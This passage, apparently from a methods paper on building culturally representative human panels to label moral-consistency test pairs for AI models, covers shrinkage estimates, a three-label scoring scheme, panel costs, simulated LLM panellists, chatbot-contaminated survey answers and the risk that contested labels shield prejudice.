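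With many groups, a multilevel model usually moves each group's estimate towards the average, and moves small groups the most. This reduces noise but can also understate real dissent. Suppose that, on average, 85% of people in each group call age irrelevant, and that groups typically differ from this by 10 points. If B's own figure of 40% has a standard error of 11 points, a simple model would give it a weight of 10² / (10² + 11²), or 0.45, and estimate about 65%. If 200 people from B had answered in the same proportions, the estimate would be about 45%. The tester should therefore publish the raw figures as well as the model's estimates.

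The multilevel model requires the tester to define the groups in advance, so it can't reveal a division that nobody thought to record. The tester can first use consensus analysis on a pilot study to look for unexpected divisions, then recruit enough people on each side to estimate *d*.

### Three labels and separate scores

Once the groups' answers are clear enough, each pair can get one of three labels.

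| Label | What the panels say | How to score a model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant in all groups | At least 80% of every group say the feature should not matter | Count every flip as an error |
| Relevant in all groups | At least 80% of every group say it should matter, and in the same direction | Count a missing or opposite change as an error |
| Contested | Anything else | Report flips and their direction, but don't count them as errors |

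The requirement about direction is needed for features such as whether a lie was told out of modesty, which one group may count in the lie's favour and another against it. For the second label, the tester should also expect a changed verdict only when the panellists' own verdicts changed.

The 80% threshold is a convention, and a tester could defend 75% or 90%. Choosing the threshold before seeing the results and publishing each group's figures are more important than the exact number. In the example, group B is split eight to twelve. That differs from a case where 95% of one group oppose 95% of another, although both pairs are contested.

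Averaging the three scores would recreate the original problem. With separate scores, models X and Y from the earlier example would tie on the uncontested pairs and differ only in how often and in which direction they flip on the contested ones. A developer in A might prefer Y and a developer in B might prefer X, but both could see that the models don't differ in reliability.

Pairs whose difference is morally relevant in all groups, such as taking £5 versus taking £50,000, would identify a model that never flips its judgment because it ignores every difference.

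Each new population can remove pairs from the first category but can't add any. A test for worldwide use might therefore keep few pairs beyond those about weather and décor. That would be disappointing, but it would accurately describe how much the groups agree. A company that operates only in A could use A's labels, as long as it didn't present the result as a general measure of moral consistency.

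### Cost and the limits of countries

Such a panel costs much more than two experts and 30 stories. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 participants. If 100 people from each of eight groups judge 200 pairs, a tester needs 160,000 answers about relevance. At a minute each and the same rate of pay, they would cost £24,000. Asking for a verdict as well would double the cost, and translation, platform fees and fieldwork would add more.

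A tester can save money by starting with 20 people per group, which would cost £4,800 for the relevance question, and spending the rest of the budget on pairs whose results are unclear. Pairs about picnics probably need only the first round.

Countries are poor substitutes for cultures. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, found two models of severe bleeding after childbirth within one part of rural Bangladesh. Traditional birth attendants tended towards one, and professionally trained attendants towards the other. People who share a language can also disagree. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which raters from five English-speaking countries, including Singapore and South Africa, disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

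D3CODE gives mixed evidence on whether grouping people by their values works better than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters according to their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One cluster had more internal agreement (0.18) than any region, but members of another agreed less with one another (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10). The most practical approach is to record region, religion, education and class, and then test which of them predict panellists' answers. Dividing the panel in more ways makes each group smaller, so the tester should confirm any surprising difference between groups with new panellists.

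### When AI supplies the answers

Simulating panellists with language models would cost far less than recruiting people, but a simulated panel could misjudge the consensus on some topics and understate disagreement on others. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used cultural consensus theory to compare ten models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in ten countries. On ethical values and norms, the models' consensus matched the human one on only 34% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 50% in more homogeneous ones. On religious values, the match was much better, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. Most of these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

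The personas that Dao-Sy and colleagues used to represent each country have the second problem. In the two models they checked, any two personas from a country made the same choice in about 95% of Moral Machine dilemmas, and all 20 countries passed the test for a shared answer key. Dao-Sy and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the personas are coherent. But the personas all come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether real people in that country agree.

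Real panellists may also let a chatbot answer for them. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of online survey responses may be compromised, and a study in which AI-mediated answers made up as much as 45% of submissions. Suppose chatbots supply 45% of a group's answers and always call age irrelevant. B's share would rise from 40% to 67%, still below the threshold. But a group whose true share was 70% would rise to 83.5%, and the tester would wrongly certify the pair. If panellists everywhere used the same few chatbots, their groups would also look more alike than they are. In-person interviews would largely prevent this but would cost more.

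### When a contested label protects a prejudice

If disagreement from any one group is enough to mark a pair as contested, a prejudiced group can protect a model with the same prejudice from being marked wrong. This could happen in the earlier case of the landlord who turns away a divorced woman.

This could happen often. In D3CODE, the regions' majorities differed most on comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, so pairs that could expose a prejudice may be the ones on which panels disagree most. But the average spread was about what would result if a coin toss decided each region's majority, so opinion within regions may simply have been close to even.

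Labeling a pair as contested doesn't mean that both verdicts are defensible. Keeping contested pairs in the test and scoring them separately at least shows how the model treats divorced women.

The tester should also recruit people whom the feature disadvantages, let them answer privately, and report their answers separately. A random sample of 100 people might include only a few divorced women, for example, and their views would barely affect their group's average.

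Finally, the tester can count a flip on a contested pair as an error if there is a strong moral argument for doing so, as there is for ignoring caste when a hospital allocates a ventilator. The tester has to name these pairs and publish the argument, so a reader who rejects it can recalculate the score without them. This responds to the possible objection that the tester gets to make the final decision, which the panels were supposed to prevent.
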